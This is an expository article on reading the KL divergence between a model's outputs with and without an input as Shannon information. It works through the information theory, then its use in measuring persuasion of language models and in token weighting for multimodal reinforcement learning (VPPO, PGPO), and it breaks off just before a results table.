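# Change in a model's output when an input is removed, read as Shannon information

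## Two output distributions and the measures that compare them

The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It can measure how much an input matters to a language model, or to a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text. Researchers give the model a question together with an input such as a photograph or a passage, run it again on the question alone, and compute the divergence between the two distributions over answers. The result is often called the information gained from the input. Some people also treat a large value as a sign that the model understood the input.

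"Information" here has a technical meaning from information theory, the branch of mathematics that Claude Shannon, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, founded with *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). Whether that meaning fits this use of the divergence depends on details of the definitions that are easy to miss.

### A photograph and a question

Suppose someone shows a model a photograph and asks whether the animal in it is a cat or a dog, allowing only those two answers. The model gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and "dog" a probability of 0.1. This pair of probabilities is the with-input output, written P_x, where x is the photograph. The person then removes the photograph and repeats the question, and the model gives each answer a probability of 0.5. This second pair is the without-input output, P_0. There are several ways to remove the photograph, and they can give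 different results. Whatever stays in place both times, in this case the question, is the retained context.

Both distributions describe the model's answers. If a program draws 1,000 answers at random from P_x, about 900 will be "cat", even if the animal is a dog.

### Surprisal and entropy

The simplest measure applies to a single answer y. Its surprisal is the logarithm of one over its probability:

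surprisal(y) = log2 (1 / P(y))

Surprisal measures how unexpected an answer is, in bits, where one bit is the surprisal of a fair coin landing heads. Without the photograph, each answer has a surprisal of 1 bit. With the photograph, the surprisal of "cat" falls to 0.152 bits and that of "dog" rises to 3.322 bits.

Entropy is the average surprisal, with each answer weighted by its own probability:

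H(P) = Σ P(y) log2 (1 / P(y))

Entropy measures how uncertain the answer is before one is drawn. P_0 has an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for two possible answers. P_x has 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.469 bits. Cover and Thomas (2006) explain entropy through a guessing game in their standard textbook, *Elements of Information Theory*. Suppose a player must identify which of four values was drawn, and the values have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. A player who asks about the most likely value first, then the next most likely, needs 1.75 yes-or-no questions on average, which equals the entropy in bits. In general, the best strategy needs an average number of questions between the entropy and the entropy plus one.

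### The divergence, worked through

The divergence compares the two outputs answer by answer:

D(P_x || P_0) = Σ P_x(y) log2 (P_x(y) / P_0(y))

Each answer contributes the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its old one, weighted by the new probability.

| Answer | Without photograph | With photograph | Log ratio (bits) | Weighted by new probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.848 | 0.763 |
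| dog | 0.5 | 0.1 | −2.322 | −0.232 |
| Sum | | | | 0.531 |

So the divergence is 0.53 bits. Papers that use natural logarithms report the same quantity in nats, and here it would be 0.37.

Kullback and Leibler (1951) introduced the measure in *On information and sufficiency* as a generalization of Shannon's 1948 definition of information. It now has several names. Cover and Thomas call it relative entropy, but Shannon had already used that phrase for the ratio of a source's entropy to the highest entropy it could have with the same symbols.

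Coding gives the clearest explanation of what these 0.53 bits measure. If a clerk has to send a long run of the model's answers as binary digits, and expects them to follow P_0, half cats and half dogs, the clerk writes 0 for "cat" and 1 for "dog". No shorter code would work for such answers, and 1,000 of them take 1,000 digits.

But the model has the photograph, and its answers follow P_x. A clerk who knew this could save digits by coding the answers in pairs. The pair cat-cat, which occurs 81% of the time, gets the codeword 0; cat-dog gets 10, dog-cat gets 110 and dog-dog gets 111. This code averages 1.29 digits per pair, or 0.645 per answer. The best code for blocks of three averages 0.533 per answer. Shannon proved that longer blocks bring the average arbitrarily close to the entropy, here 0.469, and that no code gets below it. The informed clerk therefore needs about 469 digits for the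 1,000 answers. The first clerk uses 1,000, which is 531 more, and this surplus per answer, 0.531 digits, is the divergence.

The same reasoning works when P_0 is uneven. A code built for P_0 uses about log2 (1 / P_0(y)) bits for answer y. If the answers follow P_x, the average length is Σ P_x(y) log2 (1 / P_0(y)). The shortest possible average is the entropy of P_x, and subtracting it from the average length gives the formula for the divergence. Cover and Thomas give the general rule that a code built for q needs H(p) + D(p || q) bits on average when the true distribution is p.

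This is also why the with-input output distribution comes first. It produces the answers and therefore sets the weights, while the second distribution only supplies the old code.

### Never negative, not symmetric, no upper limit

The divergence cannot fall below zero, although single terms can, as the row for "dog" shows. The coding story makes this plausible, since the wrong code cannot beat the best one on average. The proof takes one line. Because the logarithm curves downwards, the average of some logarithms is never more than the logarithm of the average (Jensen's inequality), so

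−D(P_x || P_0) = Σ P_x(y) log2 (P_0(y) / P_x(y)) ≤ log2 Σ P_0(y) ≤ log2 1 = 0

where the sums run over the answers that P_x allows. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

The divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. Suppose that without a photograph the model gave "cat" a probability of 0.9 and "dog" 0.1, perhaps because of the question's wording, and that a blurred photograph changed both to 0.5. A code designed for the first distribution uses about 3.32 binary digits for "dog", which is now half of the answers. The average length is 1.737 digits where 1 would be enough, so the divergence is 0.74 bits, compared with 0.53 when the distributions are swapped. Because of this asymmetry, the divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense, though people often call it one.

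The blurred photograph also increased the uncertainty in the model's output, raising its entropy from 0.469 bits to 1 bit. The divergence is positive whenever the two distributions differ, whether uncertainty rises or falls. Cover and Thomas give the example of a court case, where a particular piece of new evidence may increase uncertainty even though evidence reduces it on average.

The divergence also has no upper limit, even though the entropy of a question with two answers never exceeds 1 bit. If P_x stays at 0.9 and 0.1 but the probability of "cat" without the photograph is one in a thousand, the divergence is 8.5 bits. At one in a million it is 17.5 bits, and if P_0 gives "cat" no probability at all, it is infinite. The 8.5 bits measure how badly the old code fits the new answers, not how many yes-or-no questions the photograph settled.

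### Measures that need more than one photograph

The measures so far need only two distributions. The remaining ones also need a probability p(x) for every photograph that could have come up. P_avg is the average of the with-input outputs over the photographs, weighted by p(x), so P_avg(y) is how often answer y occurs across the whole collection.

Pointwise mutual information concerns one photograph and one answer:

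pmi(x; y) = log2 (P_x(y) / P_avg(y))

It measures how far the answer's surprisal falls, in bits, once one knows which photograph the model received. The value is negative when the photograph makes the answer less likely.

Mutual information is the average of this quantity over all pairs of photograph and answer, each weighted by how often it occurs. That is the same as averaging a divergence over the photographs:

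I(X; Y) = Σ p(x) D(P_x || P_avg) = H(P_avg) − Σ p(x) H(P_x)

Mutual information measures how much, on average, knowing the photograph reduces uncertainty about the answer. It is symmetric, so knowing the answer reduces uncertainty about the photograph by the same average amount.

Suppose half the photographs in a collection show cats and half show dogs. The model outputs probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for every cat photograph, and 0.1 and 0.9 for every dog photograph. The average output is then 0.5 and 0.5, the same as P_0. In this case, each photograph's output has a divergence of 0.531 bits from both the average output and P_0, and the mutual information is also 0.531 bits.

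If the collection changes so that nine photographs in ten show cats, and the model stays the same, the average output becomes 0.82 and 0.18. The output for a cat photograph diverges from this average by 0.036 bits and the output for a dog photograph by 1.786 bits, so the mutual information is 0.211 bits. The comparison with and without the photograph does not change, because P_0 is still 0.5 and 0.5. Every photograph still scores 0.531 bits, about two and a half times the mutual information.

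The retained context adds one more refinement. In the example the question was present throughout, so all the probabilities are probabilities given that question. Conditional mutual information makes this explicit, with C for the context:

I(X; Y | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | X, C)

Here H(Y | C) is the average entropy of the answer given the context, and H(Y | X, C) is its average entropy given both the photograph and the context. The difference is how much the photograph reduces uncertainty about the answer for someone who already knows the context. The formula averages over contexts, so an experiment with a single question gives only that question's term in the average.

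How much information an input gives about the answer can depend heavily on which other inputs are known. Suppose one coin toss decides whether a photograph shows a cat or a dog, a second toss decides whether the caption reads "cat" or "dog", and a flawless model is asked whether the two agree. Someone who sees only the photograph cannot predict the answer better than chance, so the mutual information between photograph and answer is zero. For someone who has already read the caption, the photograph determines the answer, so the mutual information conditional on the caption is 1 bit.

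### Shannon's ensemble

The need for a whole collection of photographs comes from how Shannon set up the problem. A source produces a message, and a transmitter turns it into a signal. The signal travels over a channel, where noise may corrupt it, to a receiver, which reconstructs the message for its destination. An engineer has to build this system before knowing which message the source will select, so it must work for every possible message. The design depends on the set of possible messages and their probabilities, which Shannon calls the ensemble, and not on what the messages mean.

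Shannon's measures are averages over a known ensemble. Entropy is an average over messages, and conditional entropy also averages over what the receiver might see. Surprisal appears in the theory as a code length, since a message with probability p gets a codeword of about log2(1/p) binary digits. Shannon does not define an amount of information for a single message, although many later textbooks call surprisal "information".

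Weaver (1949), in *Recent Contributions to The Mathematical Theory of Communication*, an explanation of Shannon's work for a wider audience, states that the concept of information applies to a situation as a whole, not to individual messages. If a sender is equally free to choose either of two messages, the situation has one bit of information, even if one message is the whole text of the King James Bible and the other is the word "Yes". Weaver calls it misleading, though often convenient, to say that either message carries one bit.

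The choice of ensemble can change how much information the same digits carry. Shannon considers a machine that computes the digits of π. It can produce only one sequence, so its entropy is zero and nothing needs to be transmitted, since a second machine at the far end could compute the same digits. An engineer may also ignore this and build a system able to carry any sequence of digits. For that ensemble, each digit takes log2 10, or about 3.3 bits.

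The cat-or-dog model fits this scheme if one treats it as a noisy channel, with the kind of animal as input and the answer as output. Shannon's own example is a channel that carries 1,000 binary symbols a second, with zeros and ones equally likely, and gets one in a hundred wrong. Its rate is 919 bits a second rather than 990, because the uncertainty about which symbols are wrong amounts to 81 bits a second. With the balanced collection of photographs, the model is a similar channel that gets one answer in ten wrong. The remaining uncertainty is 0.469 bits per photograph, so the rate is 0.531. A model that answered 0.5 and 0.5 to every photograph would still be right half the time, but it would transmit nothing, since, as Shannon remarks, flipping a coin at the receiving end could replace such a channel.

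In that setting, 0.53 bits is information in exactly Shannon's sense. The usual experiment has only one photograph, no stated collection, and a comparison output obtained by removing the photograph. This raises two questions. The mathematical question is when the divergence of the output with the input from the output without it is an amount of information. The epistemological question is whether, when the divergence is information, a large amount of it shows that the model understood the photograph.

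## The view that the divergence is the information gained from the input

People who call the divergence "information gained" are usually thinking of an observer who revises a belief after seeing evidence. The size of the change measures how much the observer learned. Here P_0 is the old belief about the answer, the photograph is the evidence and P_x is the new belief. This interpretation comes from statistics, where it is about seventy years old.

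### What an experiment teaches

The statistician Dennis Lindley proposed a measure of this kind in 1956, in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*. He meant it for experiments done to gain knowledge about the world rather than to reach a decision. As Ebrahimi, Soofi and Soyer (2010) explain in *On the Sample Information About Parameter and Prediction*, Lindley borrowed Shannon's picture of a noisy channel, with the unknown quantity as the signal and the data as the channel's output. The experimenter starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible values of the unknown quantity, and after seeing the data uses Bayes' rule to update it to a posterior distribution. Lindley measured the information gained from one result as the entropy of the prior minus the entropy of the posterior.

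Suppose a vet thinks a cat has a 10% chance of being ill, and has a test that is right 90% of the time for both ill and healthy cats. The test comes out positive with probability 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. Half of that 0.18 comes from ill cats, so a positive result raises the probability of illness to 0.5. A negative result lowers it to 0.012.

| Test result | Chance of this result | Probability of illness afterwards | Entropy reduction (bits) | Divergence of new belief from old (bits) |
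|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.82 | 0.012 | 0.374 | 0.096 |
| Positive | 0.18 | 0.5 | −0.531 | 0.737 |
| Average | | 0.1 | 0.211 | 0.211 |

A positive result leaves the vet less certain than before, so on Lindley's measure it provides a negative amount of information. Lindley accepted this, explaining that a surprising value can leave us less sure than before the experiment (quoted in Gureckis, 2021, *A Note About Negative Information*). Lindley also proved that the average information over all possible results is never negative.

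This average is the mutual information between the illness and the test result. The divergence has the same average, but its values for the individual results are different, and most of its average comes from the rare positive result. This makes Lindley a slightly awkward authority for the view that the divergence is the information gained. The view uses Lindley's framework of prior and posterior but a different measure for a single result, as Gopalan (2015) points out in *Quantifying the information of the prior and likelihood in parametric Bayesian modeling*.

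Gopalan prefers the divergence partly because it does not depend on how one describes the unknown quantity. Suppose someone knows only that a cube's edge is between 0 and 2 metres, with every length equally likely, and then learns that it is longer than 1 metre. The divergence is 1 bit whether one describes the cube by its edge or its volume, because the change of scale stretches both distributions equally and cancels in their ratio. The entropy falls by 1 bit for the edge but rises by 1 bit for the volume, because the old distribution of volumes was concentrated at low values and the new one is more spread out. Lindley knew of this defect in the entropy difference. It affects only quantities on a continuous scale, so it does not matter for a choice between "cat" and "dog".

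### Television snow

Baldi (2002) arrives at the divergence by a different argument in *A Computational Theory of Surprise*. Baldi takes the Shannon information in a piece of data to be its surprisal, and observes that by this measure the television program with the most information is "snow", the random flicker of a set with no signal, which is also the most boring. Baldi's explanation is that surprisal measures how improbable the data are under a fixed model, whereas an observer's surprise depends on how much the data change the observer's beliefs about which model is right.

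Suppose a viewer thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the next frame will be snow. The frame has 300,000 pixels, and in snow each is black or white with equal probability. When the first frame of snow appears, the viewer becomes practically certain that the signal has gone, and the new belief diverges from the old one by about 10 bits. The second frame has a surprisal of 300,000 bits, as the first did under the snow model, but it hardly changes the viewer's beliefs, so the divergence is practically zero.

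Baldi considered using the difference between the two entropies but rejected it because it can be negative. In later work with Laurent Itti, Baldi called the divergence Bayesian surprise. Baldi showed that, in simple cases, the divergence shrinks roughly as 1/N when an observer receives the Nth piece of data, which fits the idea that the observer has less left to learn as data accumulates.

Baldi's 2002 measure differs from the one used here in two ways. It compares beliefs about models of the data rather than about answers to a question. It also puts the old belief first, D(old || new), so its average no longer equals the mutual information. For the vet's test, the average is 0.245 bits instead of 0.211.

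Baldi also grants that surprise differs from relevance. Someone searching the web for a car who comes across a picture of Marilyn Monroe may be very surprised without learning anything useful about cars.

### Information from a single input

Shannon's theory, as the previous section explained, gives averages over a whole collection of messages. Any formula for the information in one photograph is therefore an addition to the theory. A natural requirement is that the amounts for single photographs should average to the mutual information, but infinitely many formulas meet it. Two of them dominate the literature:

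specific surprise(x) = D(P_x || P_avg)

entropy reduction(x) = H(P_avg) − H(P_x)

Robert Fano proposed specific surprise in 1961. Michael DeWeese and Markus Meister defended entropy reduction in 1999, in *How to measure the information gained from one symbol*. They also proved that specific surprise is the only choice that is never negative, and that entropy reduction is the only one that is additive, meaning that the amounts from successive observations add up to the amount from all of them together. Williams and Beer (2010) report both results in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*.

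The first result is the best mathematical argument for the divergence. In outline, the proof starts with any measure that depends only on P_x and P_avg and averages to the mutual information in every collection. The difference between this measure and specific surprise must average to zero in every collection, so it must be linear in the shift from P_avg to P_x. That is, it doubles when the shift doubles and changes sign when the shift reverses. Specific surprise shrinks with the square of the shift when the shift is small, so a nonzero linear difference eventually outweighs it and makes the measure negative in one direction.

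The restriction to two distributions rules out assigning every photograph the mutual information of the whole collection. That value is never negative and has the right average, but it does not distinguish one photograph from another.

Unlike entropy reductions, the divergences for successive inputs do not always add up to the divergence between the first and last beliefs. Suppose the vet originally thought illness and health equally likely, and an earlier negative test lowered the probability of illness to 10%. If the second test is positive, the probability returns to 50%. The entropy reductions for the two tests are 0.531 and −0.531 bits, which sum to zero, the same as a direct comparison of the first belief with the last. The divergences are 0.531 and 0.737 bits, which sum to 1.268, although the divergence between the first and last beliefs is zero because they are the same.

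If the second test is also negative, the sum of the two divergences is instead too small. It is 0.627 bits, while the last belief diverges from the first by 0.905 bits. The errors cancel when averaged over both possible second results, weighted by their chances of 0.18 and 0.82. The average is 0.742 bits for both the sum of the steps and the divergence between the first and last beliefs. So a researcher who gives a model three documents in turn and adds up the divergences cannot expect the sum to equal the divergence for all three at once.

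The divergence is, however, additive over the parts of an answer. If the answer names an animal and its color, the divergence for the whole answer is the divergence for the animal plus the average divergence for the color once the animal is given. Bezzi (2018), in *Quantifying the information transmitted in a single stimulus*, found that all four measures neuroscientists had proposed for a single stimulus have this weaker property.

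Bezzi compared the four on a model of a place cell, a neuron in the hippocampus that fires when an animal is in a particular location. In the model, a rat runs at constant speed along a track with six positions. The cell fires at a variable rate in one of them, its place field, and is silent in the other five. The table uses a simplified version in which the firing rate in the place field takes one of eight equally likely values.

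| Measure | Place field (bits) | Each other position (bits) | Average (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific surprise | 2.58 | 0.26 | 0.65 |
| Entropy reduction | −1.85 | 1.15 | 0.65 |
| Average reduction in uncertainty about the rat's position, over the responses in that position | 2.58 | 0.26 | 0.65 |
| Mutual information between the response and whether the rat is in that position | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

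The place field is the most informative position on three of the measures, as expected of a cell that seems to code for that place. It is the least informative on entropy reduction, because the cell's silence outside the field is easier to predict than its firing rate inside it. Bezzi's version with a bell-shaped spread of firing rates gives the same ranking. Entropy reduction measures how reliable a response is, which a researcher may want to know, and Bezzi does not conclude that the measure is wrong.

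This behavior is a drawback, though, in a measure of the information gained from a photograph. If most photographs in a collection make a model answer "cat" with certainty, and one makes it divide its probability among eight breeds of dog, entropy reduction would rank the dog photograph last.

### An answer that flips

The two measures part most sharply when an input reverses a confident answer. Suppose the model gives "cat" 0.9 and "dog" 0.1 without the photograph, and "cat" 0.1 and "dog" 0.9 with it. Both outputs have an entropy of 0.469 bits, so the entropy reduction is zero. The divergence is

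0.1 × log2 (0.1 / 0.9) + 0.9 × log2 (0.9 / 0.1) = 0.8 × log2 9 = 2.54 bits

It is hard to accept that the photograph provided no information here. Roche and Shogenji, in *Information and Inaccuracy*, turn this intuition into an argument. They start from the principle that, other things being equal, more information puts us in a better position with respect to knowledge. Then they consider five competing hypotheses, the first with probability 0.6 and the others with 0.1 each, and several possible results of an experiment.

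| Result of the experiment | New probabilities | Entropy reduction (bits) | Divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| The leading hypothesis gains | 0.9, and 0.025 for each of the others | 1.10 | 0.33 |
| All five become equally likely | 0.2 each | −0.55 | 0.48 |
| The second hypothesis takes the lead | 0.1, 0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0 | 1.29 |

Measured by entropy reduction, a result that undermines the leading hypothesis is less informative than one that changes nothing. Roche and Shogenji remark that no sensible journal editor would agree.

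Psychologists had already argued about this in the 1990s, as Roche and Shogenji recount. In the Wason selection task, people choose which cards to turn over to test a rule, and most choose a card that looks useless. Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater argued in 1994 that this choice is reasonable because it has a high expected information gain, by which they meant a reduction in uncertainty. Jonathan Evans and David Over objected in 1996, using a case much like the flip, that uncertainty reduction cannot measure what an observation is worth to someone seeking knowledge. Oaksford and Chater replied by switching to the divergence, which did not change their calculations of expected gain because the two measures have the same average.

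A harder objection is that the Kullback-Leibler divergence is only one of many ways to measure change. Others include the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new probabilities and the sum of the squared differences, both of which are symmetric, unlike the divergence. *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment* (Ginebra, 2007) allows any non-negative convex function of the posterior as a measure of the information in an observation. Requiring the average to be the mutual information singles out the divergence, but this answers the objection only for those who already accept mutual information as the right average.

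Roche and Shogenji answer with a different interpretation. They score a belief's inaccuracy as log2(1/p), where p is the probability it gave to the true answer. After the flip, the observer thinks "dog" is 90% likely. Under this new belief, the old distribution's expected inaccuracy is 0.9 × 3.322 + 0.1 × 0.152 = 3.005 bits, and the new distribution's is 0.469 bits. The improvement is 2.536 bits, which is the divergence. The same calculation works for any two distributions, so the divergence is the improvement in expected accuracy, as judged by the observer after learning. The observer may be wrong, since the calculation does not use the truth about the animal.

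This moves the question from the choice of divergence to the choice of scoring rule, where there is a stronger argument for logarithms. A good rule should not reward people for misreporting their beliefs. Suppose the penalty were one minus the probability given to the truth. A forecaster who believes 0.8 and 0.2 would expect a penalty of 0.32 for reporting those numbers, but only 0.2 for claiming certainty. Under the logarithmic rule, the honest report always has the lowest expected penalty. When there are more than two possible answers, it is the only smooth rule, up to a choice of units, that has this property and depends only on the probability given to the true answer. Other rules with this property also take account of how the remaining probability is spread over the false answers, and they give other measures of information.

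Frankel and Kamenica (2019) proved in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty* that if a measure of uncertainty and a measure of information come from the same decision problem, the expected reduction in uncertainty equals the expected amount of information. Entropy and the divergence both come from the logarithmic score, so the expected reduction in entropy equals the expected divergence. For a single piece of news, the reduction in entropy and the divergence can still differ.

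### Where the two measures coincide

The difference between them has an exact form:

D(P_x || P_0) − [H(P_0) − H(P_x)] = Σ (P_x(y) − P_0(y)) log2 (1 / P_0(y))

The right-hand side is the difference between the average surprisal of answers drawn from P_x and that of answers drawn from P_0, both calculated using P_0. In the flip, these averages are 3.005 and 0.469 bits. If P_0 is uniform, every answer has the same surprisal, so the right-hand side is zero and the two measures agree. For example, the photograph in the previous section moved the model from even odds to 0.9 and 0.1, and both measures give 0.531 bits. The right-hand side also averages to zero over a collection of inputs if P_0 is the average of the with-input outputs. For a single input and an uneven P_0, the measures agree only by coincidence.

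Luo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Utility-Oriented Visual Evidence Selection for Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, study how to choose images that will help a vision-language model answer a question. They define the usefulness of an image as the divergence between the model's outputs with and without it, and describe this as the reduction in the entropy of the output. In their appendix, they give both formulas for a single piece of evidence and call them equivalent, but the formulas are not equivalent when P_0 is uneven.

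The mistake does not affect the paper's theorems, because the proofs use only the divergence. The proofs also take the comparison distribution to be the average over images, although the main text describes it as the output without an image. The experiments are unaffected too, because they rank images by the score a smaller model gives to the word "True" when asked whether the image is helpful. But the entropy formula, if implemented, would give zero to an image that reversed a confident answer without changing the level of confidence, and a negative score to one that made an overconfident model less certain.

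### Outputs as beliefs

All of this concerns an observer with beliefs, so applying it to a model requires treating the model's output distribution as a state of belief. Luo and colleagues do this when they describe evidence as altering the "model's belief" about the output.

For a factual question with two permitted answers, it is a small step to treat output probabilities as beliefs, so that 0.9 for "cat" means 90% confidence that the animal is a cat. But these probabilities depend on temperature, a setting that developers can adjust to make a model's choice of words more or less random. Halving it from its standard value changes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.988 and 0.012, and leaves even odds unchanged. The divergence in the original example then rises from 0.531 to 0.905 bits, although the model and photograph are the same. Anyone who treats outputs as beliefs therefore has to specify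 the temperature used.

When a model answers in free text, the divergence can also reflect a change in wording alone. Suppose that without the photograph a model answers "Cat" with probability 0.9 and "A cat" with probability 0.1, and that the photograph reverses these probabilities. The divergence is again 2.54 bits, although both answers identify the same animal. Luo and colleagues note that a divergence over whole answers mixes information from the image with variation in language. One remedy is to add up the probabilities of all answers with the same meaning before comparing the distributions. This reduces the divergence to zero in the example, but it requires someone to decide which answers mean the same thing.

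The view also requires P_0 to be the belief held before the input arrived. The two outputs come from separate runs, so "before" cannot refer to time. A defender can reply that a prior only has to be the belief of an observer who lacks the evidence, and that the run without the photograph seems to provide one. But a Bayesian observer's prior must also equal the average of the possible posteriors, weighted by the probability the observer gave each result. For the vet, this average is 0.82 × 0.012 + 0.18 × 0.5 ≈ 0.1. Likewise, P_0 should equal the average of the model's outputs over the photographs it might have received, but removing a photograph does not guarantee this.

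Even when the beliefs fit together, the link to mutual information depends on how often each input actually occurs. Gureckis distinguishes the gain an observer expects from the gain the observer actually gets. Suppose the vet still assumes that 10% of cats are ill but works in a clinic where 90% are. Now 82% of tests are positive. For first-time patients, the average entropy reduction is −0.37 bits and the average divergence is 0.62 bits. The mutual information between illness and test result in that clinic is 0.21 bits.

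## How the measure is used on language and vision-language models

Researchers use the divergence mainly to measure how strongly a piece of text affects a language model's answers and to train vision-language models. In training, they use it to find the parts of a response that depend on the image and give those parts more weight.

### Persuasive statements and susceptible questions

In *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024) studied prompts that put a statement before a question, such as "The capital of Slovenia is Oz" before a question about Slovenia's capital. The model can answer from the statement or from what it learned in training. The statement is the input, and the question is the retained context.

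The persuasion score of a statement is the divergence of the model's answer distribution with that statement from P_avg, its answer distribution averaged over all the statements that could come before the question. The definition uses P_avg rather than P_0, the output without a statement. The susceptibility score of a question is the average persuasion score over the possible statements. The persuasion score is therefore a specific surprise, and the susceptibility score is the mutual information between statement and answer for that question. Susceptibility is zero if no statement changes the answers, and it reaches its maximum, the entropy of P_avg, if the statement always determines the answer.

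Du and colleagues took 122 relations, such as a country's capital or official language, from YAGO, a database of facts. For each relation they collected 100 entities, half of them real and half invented by GPT-4, and generated 600 statements from templates. A third of the statements gave an answer plainly, a third added emphasis with a word such as "definitely", and a third denied the answer. Each relation had two open questions and two yes-or-no questions. They tested six models from the Pythia family of open language models, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters.

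A statement that mentions the entity in the question should affect the answer more than one about something else. Relevant statements did have significantly higher persuasion scores for 95–100% of the open questions and 83–100% of the yes-or-no questions, depending on the model.

In a harder test, Du and colleagues had the 6.9-billion-parameter model generate answers, and checked whether the statements that its answers agreed with had higher scores than those that left its original answer unchanged. The first group had significantly higher scores for only 59% of open questions and 34% of yes-or-no questions.

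Du and colleagues find the low figure for yes-or-no questions surprising and suggest that associations between particular words, such as "not" and "No", may explain it. But the definition allows such a result even without these associations. If a statement moves the probability of "yes" from 0.51 to 0.49, the most likely answer changes, but the divergence is only 0.001 bits. If it moves the probability from 0.6 to 0.95, the answer stays the same and the divergence is 0.48 bits. The persuasion score measures how much the distribution changes in either direction, so it does not fit the everyday meaning of "persuasion" well.

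The susceptibility scores were roughly as expected. The same model was significantly less susceptible for real entities than for invented ones on 73 of the 122 relations when the questions were open, and on 61 when they were yes-or-no. Susceptibility also fell as an entity and its answer appeared together more often in the training data, but the correlation was weak (−0.23).

Du and colleagues calculated all these figures from the distribution over the next token (a word or part of a word), because a distribution over complete answers takes a lot of computation to estimate. If a statement changes the answer from "New York" to "New Delhi", the first token may be "New" both times, and the score then doesn't reflect the change.

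### Which words depend on the image

Vision-language models often write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Developers train them to do this with reinforcement learning. In a common method called GRPO, the model writes several responses to the same problem and a program checks the final answers. Each response gets an advantage, which is the difference between its reward and the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

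Every token in a response gets the same advantage, so in a geometry solution, the number the model read off the diagram gets no more credit than the word "the". Huang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Spotlight on Token Perception for Multimodal Reinforcement Learning*, proposed using the divergence to tell such tokens apart. Their method, VPPO, computes the model's next-token distribution at each position twice, once with the real image and once with a perturbed one that carries little information. The divergence of the first from the second is the token's "visual dependency", which they define as the information gain from the image. Training then uses only the 40% of tokens with the highest values.

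On geometry and other problems that need the diagram, most tokens had a divergence near zero and a few had a large one. These few were mainly numbers, geometric terms and logical connectives. Huang and colleagues also compared several ways of choosing the tokens, using the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, an open model from Alibaba. Their baseline was DAPO, a refinement of GRPO.

| Tokens used in training | Average accuracy on eight benchmarks (%) |
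|---|---|
| All (DAPO) | 55.0 |
| Random 40% | 54.8 |
| 40% with the highest entropy | 55.7 |
| 20% with the highest entropy | 56.0 |
| 40% with the highest divergence | 57.1 |

The random choice is a control showing that training on fewer tokens does not help by itself. Entropy works less well because, according to Huang and colleagues, it misses facts that the model reads confidently from the image. For example, if the image shows "25" next to an angle, the model may be almost certain of the next token, so the entropy is low, but it could not have predicted the number without the image. A second step, which gives more weight to responses with a high average divergence, raised accuracy to 57.5%.

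### PGPO, step by step

*Not All Tokens See Equally* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea into Perception-Grounded Policy Optimization (PGPO), which keeps all the tokens but changes how much each one counts.

The model first writes a response with the image in view. A second pass then computes the probabilities of the same tokens with the image hidden. To hide it, Ye and colleagues block every image position in the attention mask, the setting that controls which earlier positions a model can draw on. This leaves the text where it was, whereas deleting the image would shift the position numbers of all the words after it, which could change the output for reasons unrelated to the picture. Masking the image does not establish that the resulting output is a true prior.

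The exact divergence at one position is a sum over more than 100,000 possible tokens. To save memory, PGPO estimates it from the one token that the model actually wrote:

score = (r − 1) − ln r, where r = P_0(token) / P_x(token)

This works because r − 1 averages to zero when tokens come from P_x, while −ln r averages to the divergence. The extra term keeps every single score from falling below zero. For the photograph that moved a model from even odds to 0.9 for "cat", the scores are:

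| Token written | How often | r | Score (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.9 | 0.556 | 0.143 |
| dog | 0.1 | 5 | 2.391 |
| Average | | | 0.368 |

The average is 0.531 bits, converted to nats, but neither token receives that score. "Dog" scores about 17 times as much as "cat", although the photograph made "dog" less likely. A single score therefore depends heavily on which token the model happened to write.

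PGPO next takes ln(1 + score) for each token, so that a few extreme values do not dominate, and rescales the results so that the lowest in the response becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Below a threshold of 0.4, a token's weight is its rescaled score divided by 0.4. Above it, the weight rises from 1 to 3. In a response of four tokens with rescaled scores of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1, the weights are 0, 0.25, 1 and 3. PGPO then scales the weights to add up to the number of tokens, which gives 0, 0.24, 0.94 and 2.82. Each token's advantage is the advantage of the whole response multiplied by its weight. If the final answer was wrong, the advantage is negative and the same weights concentrate the penalty on the image-dependent tokens.

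The rescaling removes the absolute amounts, so the token with the highest divergence in a response gets a score of 1 whether that divergence is 0.1 nats or 10 nats. PGPO only requires the divergence to rank and space the tokens within a response sensibly, so it would work equally well if the numbers were not amounts of information.

### What the tests of PGPO found

Ye and colleagues checked the scores on the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL before using them in training. They asked GPT-5 to read the model's solutions to image-heavy problems from the MathVerse benchmark and mark the words that nobody could work out without the image. The marked words had a significantly higher average divergence than the rest. That difference may partly reflect word type, which weakens the comparison as a check. GPT-5 presumably marked mostly numbers, nouns, verbs and adjectives, which Ye and colleagues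 had separately found to score higher than other words, while the unmarked words included function words such as "the" and "is".

A second test avoids this problem by comparing objects with other objects. The model wrote captions for 5,000 photographs from MSCOCO, a collection in which people have labeled the objects in each picture. The divergence was higher on average for objects in the photographs than for objects the model had made up. Ye and colleagues conclude that made-up objects come mostly from language patterns the model has learned. Because this is a difference between averages, it does not show that the divergence can separate real objects from made-up ones in an individual caption.

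In both tests the model always wrote its most likely token, but the estimator's guarantee holds only for tokens drawn at random from P_x. In the example above, a model that always writes "cat" would score 0.143 nats, below the divergence of 0.368. If Ye and colleagues used the estimator here too, their averages are not averages of the divergence.

The main evidence for PGPO is its effect on accuracy. The table shows averages over seven benchmarks, with the image-heavy part of MathVerse counted twice.

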